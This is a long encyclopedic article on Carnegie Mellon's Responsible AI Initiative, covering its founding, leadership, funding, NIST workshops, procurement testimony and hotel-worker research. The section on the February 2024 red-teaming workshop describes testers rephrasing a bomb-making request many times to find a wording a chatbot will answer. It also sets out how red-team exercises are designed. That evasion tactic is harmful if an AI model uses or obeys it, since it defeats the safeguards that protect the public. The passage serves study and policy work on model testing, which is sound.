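# Carnegie Mellon University's Responsible AI Initiative: Founding, Structure and Funding

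## The launch in April 2022

Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), a private research university in Pittsburgh, launched the Responsible AI Initiative in the spring of 2022 under three professors, Jodi Forlizzi, Rayid Ghani and Hoda Heidari. The university-wide program focuses on how people should design, deploy and govern artificial intelligence (AI) so that the public benefits. It is based in the Block Center for Technology and Society, a research center whose stated mission is to study the economic, organizational and policy effects of new technologies and to devise policies that spread the benefits more widely.

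CMU had a long record of building AI before the initiative. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the field's first programs there in the 1950s. The university opened its Robotics Institute in 1979 and made computer science a separate college, the School of Computer Science, in 1988. By 2017, the school had AI work in seven departments, with more than 100 faculty and nearly 1,000 students, according to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Debuts Initiative to Combine Disparate AI Research* (2017). The article covered CMU AI, an earlier effort to connect this work. Andrew Moore, then the school's dean, justified CMU AI on technical grounds, arguing that AI would become more sophisticated only if specialists in its different branches worked together more closely. The 2022 initiative also aimed to connect scattered researchers, but it drew on a wider group and had a different reason for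 connecting them.

Part of that wider pool came from the Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy, where CMU had established the Block Center. Ramayya Krishnan was for a time both dean of the college and faculty director of the center. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team to Manage AI Risk*, he makes the promotional claim that CMU is "the epicenter of AI". He also stresses the responsible use of AI in "consequential societal systems", those that seriously affect people's lives, which is close to the initiative's own theme.

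### What CMU means by "responsible AI"

The fullest statement of the initiative's aims is on its own web page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI Initiative at CMU*. According to the page, people must design, develop and deploy AI in a way that ensures accountability and transparency and leads toward "a more just and equitable world". The page lists ten fields whose researchers should contribute, including philosophy and the arts. A later Block Center page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI*, puts fairness first and adds an interest in how AI affects individuals and communities.

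These goals are fairly loose. CMU does not give a test on either page for telling a responsible system from an irresponsible one, or specify which measure of fairness counts and who gets to apply it. That may be deliberate. In the university release *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (Spice, 2021), Jason Hong, a CMU professor of human-computer interaction, gave examples of unfairness, including image-recognition software that works worse for Black people and advertisements for better-paid jobs that only men see. He said researchers were developing tools to improve fairness in a quantitative sense, but many blind spots "defy pure quantification".

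Heidari's research makes the phrase more concrete. Susie Cribbs profiled her in *Building Accessibility* (2022), in the School of Computer Science's magazine, The Link, and described how engineers build an automated decision system with machine learning, software that finds statistical patterns in past data. They first decide whether machine learning suits the problem, given the data they have. They then inspect the data and correct glaring biases, fit a statistical model that can make predictions about new cases, and test and validate it. If all goes well, they put it to use and should then watch for unintended consequences.

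Each stage involves a choice about values as well as a technical one. In a hypothetical example from child welfare, one of the areas Heidari works on, a county wants software to rank reports of child neglect by urgency. Someone has to decide whether the reports should be ranked this way. The county's records may cover some families in much more detail than others, because poorer families deal with public agencies more often. A model can fit most cases well and still miss the pattern in a smaller group. A tool that advises a caseworker also differs from one that decides alone, even if the code is identical. Heidari tries to measure unfairness and find the stage at which it arose. She asks whether the quality of the data is mainly to blame or whether the type of model has failed to capture how the groups differ.

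The initiative's texts deal mostly with how institutions use AI on people and who answers for the results. Research often called AI safety or alignment focuses instead on whether people could still direct or stop an AI system that matched or surpassed them. Some people at CMU worry about one of these problems, and some about both. In *From emotional bonds with chatbots to the impact of AI on government*, Robinsonjohnson (2025) described two of them clashing on stage at a CMU summit. Carol J. Smith compared releasing AI to allowing unregulated microwave ovens into kitchens. Someone asked her colleague Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, for his "probability of doom", his estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.

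### From a research award to an announcement

The idea for the initiative seems to have come from a set of research awards. In February 2021, three CMU teams won funding from the Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, sponsored by Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research. Spice reported that one project was on new methods for detecting bias, another on translating fairness goals into public policy, and the third on speech recognition that works for a more diverse range of people. Heidari led the policy project. Her profile on ExpertFile, an online directory of experts, lists a $600,000 grant covering education, criminal justice, and health and human services (*Hoda Heidari*).

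Cribbs wrote in The Link that conversations among the three CMU faculty members who earned the award "sparked" the initiative. That sentence is the only publicly known account of its origin. Cribbs does not name the other two winners, and they may not have been Forlizzi and Ghani, the professors who went on to lead the initiative with Heidari. She was profiling Heidari for the school's own magazine, so her account naturally starts from Heidari's grant. West Virginia University's speaker biography, *Hoda Heidari*, calls her a co-founder, which is consistent with this account, although speakers usually supply their own biographies.

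It is not known who first proposed the initiative to the university's leadership or when planning began. If Cribbs is right that the talks followed the awards, the planning took place within a little over thirteen months, between Spice's release, dated 19 February 2021, and CMU's launch announcement, which ExpertFile dates to 1 April 2022. The part of the announcement that ExpertFile reproduces names the Block Center as the initiative's home and describes faculty from the School of Computer Science and Heinz College as its driving force.

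### The panel

CMU marked the launch with an hour-long panel discussion, most likely on Monday, 4 April 2022, though no known report states the day. At 7:30 that Monday evening, the website of the Observer-Reporter, a western Pennsylvania newspaper, posted a story from the business outlet Pittsburgh Inno, *Responsible AI Initiative launches at Carnegie Mellon University following panel discussion including* (2022). The headline suggests that the panel was already over. Technical.ly, a local technology news site, wrote that the initiative had launched "this week" with a panel, and ExpertFile dates that article to Tuesday, 5 April. If both dates are correct, the panel took place on Monday.

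The directory is the least reliable part of this evidence. It lists the Technical.ly article under the wrong title and dates the NSF-Amazon release three days too early. If its date for the article is also a few days off, "this week" could mean the last days of March and Friday, 1 April, the date the directory gives for CMU's own announcement. Monday is still the more likely date.

No recording of the discussion is known either. The only known account of the speakers' arguments is one reporter's selection of quotations in Technical.ly, which will have left out much of the hour-long discussion.

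Ghani, who moderated, holds posts in both of the schools behind the initiative, in the School of Computer Science's Machine Learning Department and in Heinz College. He was chief scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 election campaign, started a fellowship called Data Science for Social Good, and joined the CMU faculty in 2019, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Answers*. He opened by saying that the core of the initiative was "not about developing AI for the sake of AI". He wanted it to be centered on people, communities and the problems of society, and to support efforts across CMU that turn research into practical results.

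In the last part of that, Ghani was describing support for work that others at CMU were already doing. Heidari made a similar point in The Link that summer, saying that faculty had already had an effect outside the university and that the initiative's goal was to "amplify that impact" and make the work more visible. An organization of this kind can do a lot of good without producing much that is distinctly its own, but it is hard to tell afterwards what it achieved and what its professors would have done anyway.

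The first of the panelists' concerns was that people often do not understand exactly what a given AI system does. Sorelle Friedler, who handled data and democracy as an assistant director in the White House's science and technology office, raised this problem. She had earlier co-founded one of the main academic conferences on fairness in computing, and *Sorelle Friedler*, a profile from the privacy research group EPIC, lists the fairness and interpretability of machine learning as her research field. In basic science, this lack of understanding puts results at risk, and the same problem arises in areas that affect people more directly. There, she asked that people understand high-stakes systems "really quite well" and make sure they want these decisions made in that way. The second request goes further than the first, because a court could understand a risk-scoring program perfectly and still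 conclude that no program should do the scoring.

Friedler was working on the same questions at the White House, where her work included the AI Bill of Rights, a document setting out what Americans should be able to expect of AI systems. She presented it while it was still in development, at an Atlantic Council webinar on 26 May 2022. Ghani was also on the webinar's panel.

Claudia Juech, vice president for data and society at the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charitable funder of data and AI work, spoke about nonprofits, which increasingly use data and AI, often with good intentions, and serve some of the most vulnerable people. She argued that what a nonprofit does today may be safe and meet every standard, but might also enable governments to do something else in the future. Technical.ly gives no example from her, but one would be a shelter that keeps careful digital records on migrants.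 The records help the shelter, but a later government with a different policy could use them to find the same people. Even an honest review could miss this kind of harm if it happens only once, before the system is used, because the harm comes from a later change in who holds the data and what they want with it.

Heidari, the only panelist from CMU, discussed participatory design, a remedy many in the field favor, in which the people a system will affect help to shape it. She welcomed the recent growth of such efforts but called the existing frameworks "limited in scope". Too often, designers ask for input from communities with which they have no relationship. "So the question should be, how do we build those relationships?" she asked. Her question also applies to the initiative itself, since its Carnegie Mellon University page promises to work and "co-design" with local communities. By her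 argument, that promise is worth little until the university has spent time with those communities on terms they accept. In the remarks that survive, she did not explain how to build those relationships.

Paula Goldman, chief ethical and humane use officer at Salesforce, gave the most concrete example. Keith Block, the Block Center's founding donor, had once helped to run the business software company. Goldman said that Salesforce considers the final effect of its products on society and how to "create a feedback loop". An internal advisory council on ethical use debates the technologies the company makes. She credited such debate with the company's decision not to offer a facial recognition product. Salesforce also bars customers from using its image-analysis software for facial recognition, which is harder because it requires policing what they do. She argued that other organizations should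 set up similar feedback with people of all backgrounds.

Goldman's example shows that a company can turn an ethical objection into a rule about what it sells. It is harder to judge how much Salesforce gave up. Its main business is software for managing customer relations, so it could give up facial recognition more easily than a company that depended on it. Goldman was also speaking about her own employer, and the published account records no challenge to her claim or any other disagreement among the panelists. Juech's worry about future uses would have been a fair question to put to a company that stores other organizations' data.

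### Pittsburgh in 2022

Technical.ly described the initiative as one of many recent Pittsburgh efforts to ensure that technologists learn to use AI responsibly, and named two others. The Partnership to Advance Responsible Technology had issued its inaugural report on the subject earlier that year, and the University of Pittsburgh's Institute for Cyber Law, Policy and Security had just completed a study of public algorithms used locally.

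Both of those efforts had produced a finished document, while CMU planned a continuing program of workshops, research projects and community events. The university left much of the content open, saying the initiative would evolve partly with the interests and priorities of its partners in government, industry, nonprofits and the community. Interested students and faculty could write in to join.

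## Its place in the Block Center and its ties to the university's AI ethics program

The Block Center is about four years older than the Responsible AI Initiative and started with a different subject. CMU announced it on 22 February 2018, with a lead gift of $15 million from Keith Block and his wife, Suzanne Kelley. The university's release, *Carnegie Mellon Launches Block Center to Examine Societal Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2018), placed the center in Heinz College and gave it an initial focus on the future of work, meaning how technology changes the ways people at every skill level make a living. The release does not mention artificial intelligence. The center did not yet exist when it was announced; the release says CMU "will create" it, and the Block Center's *About Us* page dates its founding to 2019.

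AI became a theme of its own within a few years. When CMU hired an executive director for the center in February 2023, its announcement, *Steve Wray Named Executive Director for CMU's Block Center*, listed three subjects for the center: the future of work, the responsible use of AI and analytics for social good, and innovation that reduces inequality. By August 2025, the Block Center's home page listed only the first two as its "focus areas". In January 2026, the site menu on the center's *Publications* page used the short names "Responsible AI" and "Future of Work" for them.

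### Initiative or focus area?

CMU describes the Responsible AI Initiative as "a university-wide initiative housed at the Block Center". The initiative's web pages are on the center's site, and its events carry the center's name. The School of Computer Science also supports the initiative by providing people. At the launch, Technical.ly reported support from the school's faculty and from "members of the Dean's Office staff", presumably the same school's. No public charter sets out which decisions belong to the center and which to the initiative.

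The university-wide initiative is part of the Block Center. In the 2023 hiring announcement, CMU called the center itself a "university-wide center" housed within Heinz College. However, Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics of AI*, a page about work in the humanities college and the School of Computer Science, describes the center as "Heinz College-focused".

The line between the initiative and the center's own AI work is least clear on the center's Responsible AI page. Carnegie Mellon University first refers there to "our Responsible AI focus area", which would make it one of the center's research themes, but two paragraphs later describes Responsible AI as a university-wide initiative. Further down, the university says the Block Center supports the projects but credits the "Responsible AI (RAI) initiative" with influencing policy. The name of the center's other theme is similarly ambiguous.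 The Block Center's page *The Future of Work Initiative* covers research on how new machines affect workers, and "initiative" there seems to mean little more than a line of work at Heinz College.

If the Block Center pays for a professor's project on biased software, the project falls within the focus area but is not necessarily the initiative's work. It is safer to credit the initiative only where a document names it, and to check who else the document names.

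### The co-leads and the advisory council

The initiative is based in Heinz College, the university's policy college, but its three co-leads all work in the School of Computer Science. Jodi Forlizzi is the Herbert A. Simon Professor in Computer Science and Human-Computer Interaction. Rayid Ghani divides his post between the school and Heinz. Hoda Heidari is an assistant professor in the school's Machine Learning Department and its Software and Societal Systems Department, and has a looser affiliation with Heinz.

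The advisory council is where "university-wide" has the most substance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Leadership Team*, an undated page from the initiative's earlier years, has nine members on it:

| Member | Part of CMU | Field or post |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | School of Computer Science | not stated |
| Rupert Croft | Mellon College of Science | physics |
| Amelia Haviland | Heinz College | statistics and health policy |
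| Kristin Hughes | College of Fine Arts | not stated |
| Tae Wan Kim | Tepper School of Business | business ethics |
| Alex John London | Dietrich College of Humanities and Social Sciences | ethics and philosophy |
| Carol J. Smith | Software Engineering Institute, AI Division | human-machine interaction |
| Molly Wright Steenson | Office of the Provost | vice provost for faculty, also in the School of Design |
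| Conrad Tucker | College of Engineering | mechanical engineering |

The council had one member from each of CMU's seven schools and colleges, one from the provost's office and one from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center that CMU runs. It was apparently set up to represent every college. CMU's page lists the group under the heading "Advisory Council and Interim Leadership" but doesn't identify which members were interim leaders or what they led. It is hard to tell what the council did, because the page gives no meeting dates, terms of office or decisions.

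### Three directors in fifteen months

Ramayya Krishnan led the Block Center as its founding faculty director until July 2025. Carnegie Mellon University then announced that Kirsten Martin, a specialist in the ethics of technology, would take over as interim faculty director while remaining dean of Heinz College. The university said Krishnan would keep working with many of the center's projects.

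Steve Wray, who came from an economic consulting firm in Philadelphia, became executive director in February 2023. He handled operations and worked with the faculty leaders to set strategy and widen the center's reach. By January 2026 he had left to become Pittsburgh's director of economic development, Technical.ly reported. After he left, the center's faculty director for most of 2026 was an interim who also ran a college.

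The permanent successor is Michael Luca, a Heinz College economist who studies how the design of online platforms shapes behavior. Crow (2026), in *CMU Block Center director Michael Luca on AI regulation and tech*, reported his appointment on 28 September. Luca told her that whichever policies lawmakers choose, society needs a clearer view of their effects, and that he hoped the center could provide it. This economist's program of measuring effects could include AI fairness, but fairness is not its starting point.

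### Does the initiative still operate?

As of December 2026, the initiative still nominally exists, but how much of it operates as a separate program is doubtful. CMU has not publicly announced its end. The center's Responsible AI page still describes it in the present tense, though the page's "Recent AI News" includes a conference from April 2024.

The co-leads' own descriptions are no clearer. In July 2024, Carnegie Mellon University called Heidari co-lead of the "university-wide Responsible AI Initiative" when it introduced the team for another AI project. On his website in November 2026, Ghani listed "Co-Lead, CMU Responsible AI Initiative" among his current affiliations, but a few lines below he wrote that he "was the co-founder and co-lead". He may have stepped down and forgotten to change the list, or he may have used the wrong tense.

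The center's staff pages are inconclusive. In November 2026, the Block Center's *Our People* page listed a team of six, including Luca, with Kait Pendrak as senior associate director and nobody in Wray's old post. None of their titles mentions the initiative. Forlizzi is one of the center's six advisors. Ghani and Heidari are not, but this is weak evidence that they have left, because the center also has 115 affiliates and Ghani still lists the Block Center among his affiliations.

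The Block Center has meanwhile begun describing itself more broadly. In May 2026 it wrote of guiding "the responsible use of technology", without singling out AI. In December the initiative did not appear on the center's home page. The page led with a September forum in Washington on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, and invited students to write short reflections on technology for a monthly $250 prize. The initiative has most likely become just a label for the center's AI work. A dated event or publication from late 2026 under the initiative's own name would be good evidence against this, but none is known.

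### The K&L Gates Initiative

People easily confuse the Responsible AI Initiative with another CMU program on a similar subject, the K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies. That program grew out of a $10 million gift from the law firm K&L Gates in 2016, six years before the Responsible AI Initiative began. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics in Computational Technologies*, its purpose is to clarify the ethical and social issues that arise when people develop or use computational technologies. These issues include fairness, individual autonomy, community empowerment and accountability, most of which would also fit the Responsible AI Initiative.

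The two programs differ more clearly in how CMU set them up. The K&L Gates Initiative has an endowment and two named professorships, and no research center oversees it. The two professors who hold those chairs lead the initiative. London, a philosopher in Dietrich College, is the K&L Gates Professor of Ethics and Computational Technologies. Heidari holds the career development chair of the same name, a type of post universities usually give to early-career faculty.

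CMU's public pages do not give the year London or Heidari took the chair. London still held the Clara L. West professorship when the Responsible AI Initiative put him on its advisory council, so he moved to the K&L Gates chair after that. Heidari had hers by March 2024.

Heidari has therefore co-led both programs. London has advised the Responsible AI Initiative, served as the Block Center's chief ethicist and is now one of the center's six advisors. With so few people involved, the choice of which program's name goes on an event can be nearly arbitrary, most clearly in the case of a workshop that carried both names.

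### The red-teaming workshop of February 2024

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary technical guidance, to produce guidelines by 26 July 2024 on red-teaming for generative AI, which produces text or images. On 23 February 2024, CMU brought researchers, company staff and a NIST official to its campus for a day to help with the guidelines.

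Red-teaming began as a military and security exercise in which one group plays the enemy and attacks its own side's defenses. The executive order defined the AI version as a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often by adversarial methods and in cooperation with its developers. The flaws might be discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, or ways to misuse the system. For example, a tester might try a hundred phrasings of a request for bomb-making instructions to see whether a chatbot that refuses one will answer another.

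CMU's documents differ on who hosted the workshop, and the university apparently saw no need to distinguish between the Block Center and the Responsible AI Initiative. The event page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI*, lists the Responsible AI Initiative and the K&L Gates Initiative as sponsors, though its header gives the wrong year, 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *News* page gives the same two hosts and the correct date. The press release, Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI*, instead names the Block Center and the K&L Gates Initiative as hosts and omits the Responsible AI Initiative. The white paper that came out of the workshop in March, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), names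 the Block Center as a host in the introduction and "the Block Center's Responsible AI initiative" as a sponsor one paragraph later.

Elham Tabassi of NIST opened with the agency's duties under the order. Heidari then explained that her research group had compared public reports on six recent red-teaming exercises in the technology industry and found that companies used the term for very different activities. The teams could be subject experts, random samples of community members, or other language models, and they tested models either before or after release. One company might do a single round, while another used the first round to decide where to look next. Some companies published examples of the bad behavior they found, while others judged their findings "too sensitive" to publish. The reports often did not explain what the company had done to fix the problems.

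She also criticized vague targets. Companies often asked testers simply to look for "harmful" behavior, apparently hoping that they would explore every kind of risk. Heidari worried that this pushes testers toward whatever is easy to find. Suppose a company gives thirty contractors an afternoon to make a chatbot misbehave. They will probably get plenty of insults from it. They may also report nothing on biological weapons, but if none of them knows any biology, that result is worthless, and a reader of the summary could still find it reassuring.

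Her remedy was a list of questions that NIST's guidelines should make testers answer:

- **Before the exercise:** What exactly is under test, the bare model or the whole product with its safeguards? Which threat and which weakness are the testers looking for? What would count as success, and who is on the team and why?
- **During it:** How much time, computing power and access to the model do the testers have, and does that match what a real attacker would have? What instructions do they get, given that instructions steer what people look for?
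- **Afterwards:** Who can see the report, and who can verify it? Did the exercise work by the standard set at the start? Is there a plan for "blue-teaming", the defensive work of fixing what the red team found?

Individual professors were doing this work before either initiative took it up. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) had raised the same questions in January, a month before the workshop. Heidari wrote the paper with four others, and her statement in CMU's press release follows its abstract almost word for word. The workshop gave her group's research an audience that included the agency writing the guidelines, which is close to the purpose she and Ghani had described for the Responsible AI Initiative.

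Three panels followed. Zico Kolter moderated the first, on research, with Graham Neubig and Matt Fredrikson of CMU and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford. They wanted testers to treat a language model as one software component in a larger system, because the danger depends on what the model is connected to. They left open whether red-teaming has to be adversarial or can cover any search for flaws. They also raised the easily overlooked distress of people who spend their days prompting models to produce extreme content.

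Yonatan Bisk of CMU led the second panel, which was about industry practice. The panelists were Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research, and Zachary Lipton, who teaches at CMU. Lipton, another author of the January paper, was also chief scientific officer of the medical software company Abridge. The white paper reports the panelists' views without saying who held them. One described public leaderboards that draw developers in and tools that let outsiders test a model with three lines of code. Another wanted legislation to define and standardize red-teaming. The third described testing for security holes, privacy risks and malicious use at several stages of development. The panel agreed that red-teaming was crucial but could not be the only safeguard, and Heidari reached the same conclusion.

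Heidari moderated the panel on law and policy, with Krishnan, Katherine Lee of Google DeepMind and Lama Ahmad of OpenAI. Besides testing, they discussed memorization, in which a model reproduces passages from its training data. Reciting a medical record does harm that reciting a nursery rhyme does not, so testers have to look at the system in use as well as at its parts. The panelists also discussed algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. They favored policies to encourage more variety, but admitted that it is hard to say how much variety is best or how to enforce it. Another subject was a central body to which people could report AI problems, modeled on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which has handled reports of security flaws in ordinary software since 1988 and is run by CMU's Software Engineering Institute.

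The white paper ends with five points: red-teaming needs a working definition, the field needs standards and best practices, team composition matters, tests should cover whole systems as well as components, and market forces and regulation will influence how companies do red-teaming. These points are sensible but rather mild, and Heidari's list of questions would have been more useful to someone drafting guidelines. The white paper also shows less disagreement than a day of argument usually produces. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped shape guidance on how to test products like their own, yet the summary records no dispute over how much those companies should have to disclose. No public document shows what NIST took from the day.

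### Events of the K&L Gates Initiative alone

Seven weeks later, on 15 April 2024, the K&L Gates Initiative co-organized a conference in Washington, "Evaluating Generative AI Systems: the Good, the Bad and the Hype". Its partners were Georgetown Law, which provided the venue; the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group; and the GenLaw Center, which Katherine Lee runs. The Responsible AI Initiative did not help organize the conference, although the Block Center advertises it on its Responsible AI page.

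The K&L Gates Initiative is the older of the two programs and the only one with clear signs of activity in late 2026. It awarded a K&L Gates Prize in 2026, released publications from a meeting in Cambridge on clinical trials, and scheduled a conference, "Artificial Intelligence in Medicine: Opportunities and Challenges", for 5 November 2026.

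## The four stated aims and the work done under each

Carnegie Mellon University lists four aims for the Responsible AI Initiative: translating research into policy and social impact, building community and serving communities, education and training, and partnerships. The community aim commits the initiative to "co-designing" with local communities and the public. The education aim covers hands-on study and research opportunities for students, staff and faculty, and the partnerships aim covers work with others to develop and deploy AI methods and tools.

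Research is not a separate aim, but it supplies the findings for policy, students can take part in it, and the partners' tools are meant to support it. On another of the initiative's pages, CMU sorts the research into "ten main interest areas", all under the stated goal of influencing policy. CMU set no targets or deadlines for any of the aims, so they can be judged only by what people did and under whose name.

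### The NIST workshop of July 2023

The strongest evidence of work on the policy aim is a two-day workshop that CMU held with NIST in July 2023. NIST had released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January that year. The framework is voluntary, and organizations of any size can adapt it to their own uses, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance*. A bank or a city therefore has to work out much of how to apply it, and the workshop was meant to help with this.

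The framework has four functions:

- Govern covers an organization's standing rules and practices for handling risk, which apply at every stage.
- Map is the work of setting out what a system does, in what context, and what risks and benefits come with it.
- Measure means analyzing those risks and their possible effects, with both numbers and qualitative evidence.
- Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first, and how, in light of the mapping and measurement.

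The organizers asked outside organizations to bring real cases. *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, a November 2023 Carnegie Mellon white paper by the three co-leads and three colleagues, describes several. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, used data and AI to help allocate 800 beds among close to 1,000 homeless people. Its old model relied on self-reported information and an outdated data system that staff struggled to use. In 2020 the county began a new approach, with fairness reviews by outside evaluators, regular monitoring and staff involved throughout.

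The white paper presents the county's safeguards as an example of the Govern function, but the county started this work about three years before NIST published the framework. The case shows that a careful agency was already doing what NIST later recommended, but it is not evidence that the framework improves anything.

The hotel case comes closest to using the whole framework. Hotels have begun to use AI to plan housekeeping, because guests leave at different times and want their rooms cleaned at different hours. The software doesn't always account for the housekeepers' safety, and it leaves out their experience and seniority. The white paper recommends mapping the risks, measuring their severity and writing a plan to manage them, but it gives no measurements. One measurement could be how far each housekeeper pushes a cart in a day, before and after the hotel brings in the software.

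Banks wanted an alternative to credit scores for the millions of Americans without adequate access to banking or credit. They had little good data on these people and few reliable proxies, so this case was more a hope than a working system. City planners described a tool that monitors road conditions and helps staff decide which roads to repair first. City employees noticed that it tended to favor streets in the wealthiest neighborhoods, and the developers would not share their code. Another case involved an outside vendor that trims police body-camera footage to save storage space. If the vendor uses AI for this, someone has to check that it isn't cutting events that belong in the record.

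In the road case, city staff could count the streets the tool picked but couldn't find out why it picked them, and the voluntary framework gave them no power to make the vendor explain.

Government purchasing is one of four themes that the white paper draws from the discussions, and it offers a way around this. An agency can refuse to buy a product unless the seller shows how it manages risk. The white paper suggests a possible model in the vetting process of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology.

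Another theme was that developers should evaluate a system in the social setting where people use it, which means explaining its likely effects to those people and finding a way to use their unstructured feedback. Participants showed several methods of public engagement, including role-playing exercises for students, cards for discussing values, and comic-strip stories through which communities could comment on each stage of an AI project. They also demonstrated a web tool, still in development, for community evaluations. The last theme was education, where, according to the white paper, experts' confusing and contradictory terms put the public off learning about AI.

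The initiative can reasonably claim credit for this workshop. Carnegie Mellon University named it as the host in a news article and listed the three co-leads among the organizers, although the white paper's introduction names the Block Center and NIST instead. Elham Tabassi of NIST spoke, and according to the white paper's closing note, the initiative's faculty and staff wrote the paper "in coordination with" the agency. CMU held the workshop and produced the white paper, and seed grants followed. It is much less clear whether any bank, hotel or city later used the framework differently, and all known accounts of the event come from CMU.

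Other universities were doing similar work. TRAILS's *Operationalizing the Measure Function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* describes a two-day workshop that October on measurement alone, the function that CMU's cases illustrate least.

### Ghani's advice on buying AI

Rayid Ghani discussed government purchasing again on 14 September 2023, before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. In *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, Ghani (2023) pointed out that federal, state and local agencies get many of their AI systems from vendors, consultants and researchers, so better purchasing would prevent many costly problems later.

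He said that organizations too often try to buy "AI" before defining the problem they want to solve. His example was software for matching unemployed people with training programs. The main criteria have little to do with AI: whether more people find work, whether existing disparities persist, and whether the system helps employment counselors do their jobs.

His second argument, about values, was that developers have to specify exactly what a system should optimize, which mistakes are worse than others, and by how much. A loan officer makes the same judgments, but usually without stating them, and another officer may judge differently.

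Suppose, for example, that a lender loses $5,000 when a borrower defaults, and puts the cost of turning away someone who would have repaid at $1,000. If an applicant's chance of default is *p*, lending has an expected cost of 5,000*p* and refusing has an expected cost of 1,000(1 − *p*), so the lender should refuse anyone with a chance of default above one in six. If a public agency decides that a wrongful refusal also does $5,000 of harm, the cutoff rises to one in two. An applicant with a 30% chance of default gets the loan under the second rule but not the first, though the model's prediction is the same. Ghani objected that such choices are too often left to the developer.

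He made four recommendations:

1. Agencies should buy AI for a specific use, because a system that works well in one setting may do harm in another.
2. They should share common purchasing templates. A vendor would have to document what its system optimizes, how it was tested, whom it fails, how it performed over time in trials, and how people can challenge a decision. Each project would begin with a phase for settling goals and values.
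3. Communities that the system will affect should take part from the start, so that their concerns shape the request for proposals.
4. Purchasing staff need training and tools, including standards for when a system should "expire". They should also watch for long contracts that lock them in, data they can't export and hidden costs.

The vendor documentation is the most useful of these because a purchasing officer could copy most of it into a tender. Ghani wanted policymakers, developers and affected communities to decide on values together, but he did not explain who decides if they disagree. He also suggested that agencies start by working with outside organizations such as universities, which would bring work to places like CMU.

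Ghani testified as a professor. He cited a policy brief from the initiative, but Carnegie Mellon University did not mention the initiative in its article about the hearing. Ramayya Krishnan, then the Block Center's director, also testified that season about AI transparency for consumers to a Senate subcommittee (Hartle, Henninger and Kerwin, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers*).

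A bill in the same Congress, the PREPARED for AI Act, covered some of the same ground as Ghani. It would have required federal agencies to test AI before, during and after a purchase, and to include terms on data ownership and civil rights in their contracts, according to *Senate Report 118-291*. The overlap alone doesn't show that Ghani influenced the bill. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from their purchases systematically. The agencies agreed.

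### Hotel housekeepers and the software that directs them

Jodi Forlizzi's research with UNITE HERE, the largest hospitality workers' union in the United States, fits the community aim well, but it began in 2020, two years before the initiative. Her summary from June 2022, two months after the launch, lists workshops on housekeeping software, automated bartenders and mobile ordering in stadiums as already completed. Forlizzi (2022) reported in *Preparing hospitality workers and workplaces for the future of automation* that workers valued serving people face to face, felt a loss of control and were frustrated by the lack of training on new systems.

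The housekeeping study has the fullest published account. *Designing for Wellbeing* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023) examines a widely used app that assigns hotel rooms for cleaning. The researchers called it UpKeep to protect the vendor's and participants' anonymity. Between 2020 and 2022 they worked with 75 union members, all women. They held three 90-minute workshops on how the app had changed the job, with 69 participants in total. They then invited five especially fluent users to help redesign the app. Each had two one-hour sessions. In the first, she described her workarounds and suggested features, which the researchers turned into mock screens. In the second, she reviewed those screens and others based on the other women's ideas.

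Before the app, a housekeeper got a list of rooms on a clipboard and cleaned them in whatever order she liked. Most of the participants' hotels used the app to set the order. One woman described pushing a full cart between floors until her back ached. The app also missed work that wasn't on its list, such as bringing towels to a guest who stopped a housekeeper in the hallway. But it helped housekeepers report missing linen and check whether they had reached their daily workload limit.

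The redesign sessions showed that some software changes would achieve little. Participants first suggested a button for rejecting an extra room. When they saw the mock screen, they said that they couldn't realistically use the button without fear of losing their jobs, and that a coworker would have to clean the room anyway. All of them wanted to choose the order of their rooms, which the app already allowed, but most hotels had not turned the feature on. The main obstacle was therefore how hotels used the software, though Spektor and colleagues did not know whether hotels left the feature off because it cost extra or because managers needed more training.

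The study can't show how common these problems are. The pandemic kept the researchers out of hotels, so they couldn't check how each hotel had set up the app. They interviewed no managers, and most participants were active in changing their workplaces and understood the app well. Housekeepers who struggle with the app's basic functions might want something different.

The union has given its own evidence, which is rare for the work in this section. UNITE HERE (2023) told senators that it had partnered with CMU and five other universities and that the partnership had won an NSF grant. It had also asked more than one hundred housekeepers to record their assignments. In one case, a woman had 11 rooms to clean, and the software made her switch between two floors four times and change wings three times. The union has had a technology program since 2018, so it did not need CMU to alert it to the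 problem.

Bargaining produced the clearest improvements. In late 2022, before Spektor and colleagues published their study, major employers on the Las Vegas Strip agreed to let housekeepers choose the order in which they clean their rooms and to use a feature that mostly keeps them near their usual areas, Marketplace reported. Unions in other cities then used the Las Vegas wording as a starting point. In *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, Aramayo (2025) told a Senate committee that the union had settled agreements under which such programs can "recommend and not dictate". He also cited the research partnership with CMU but did not say how much it had contributed to those agreements.

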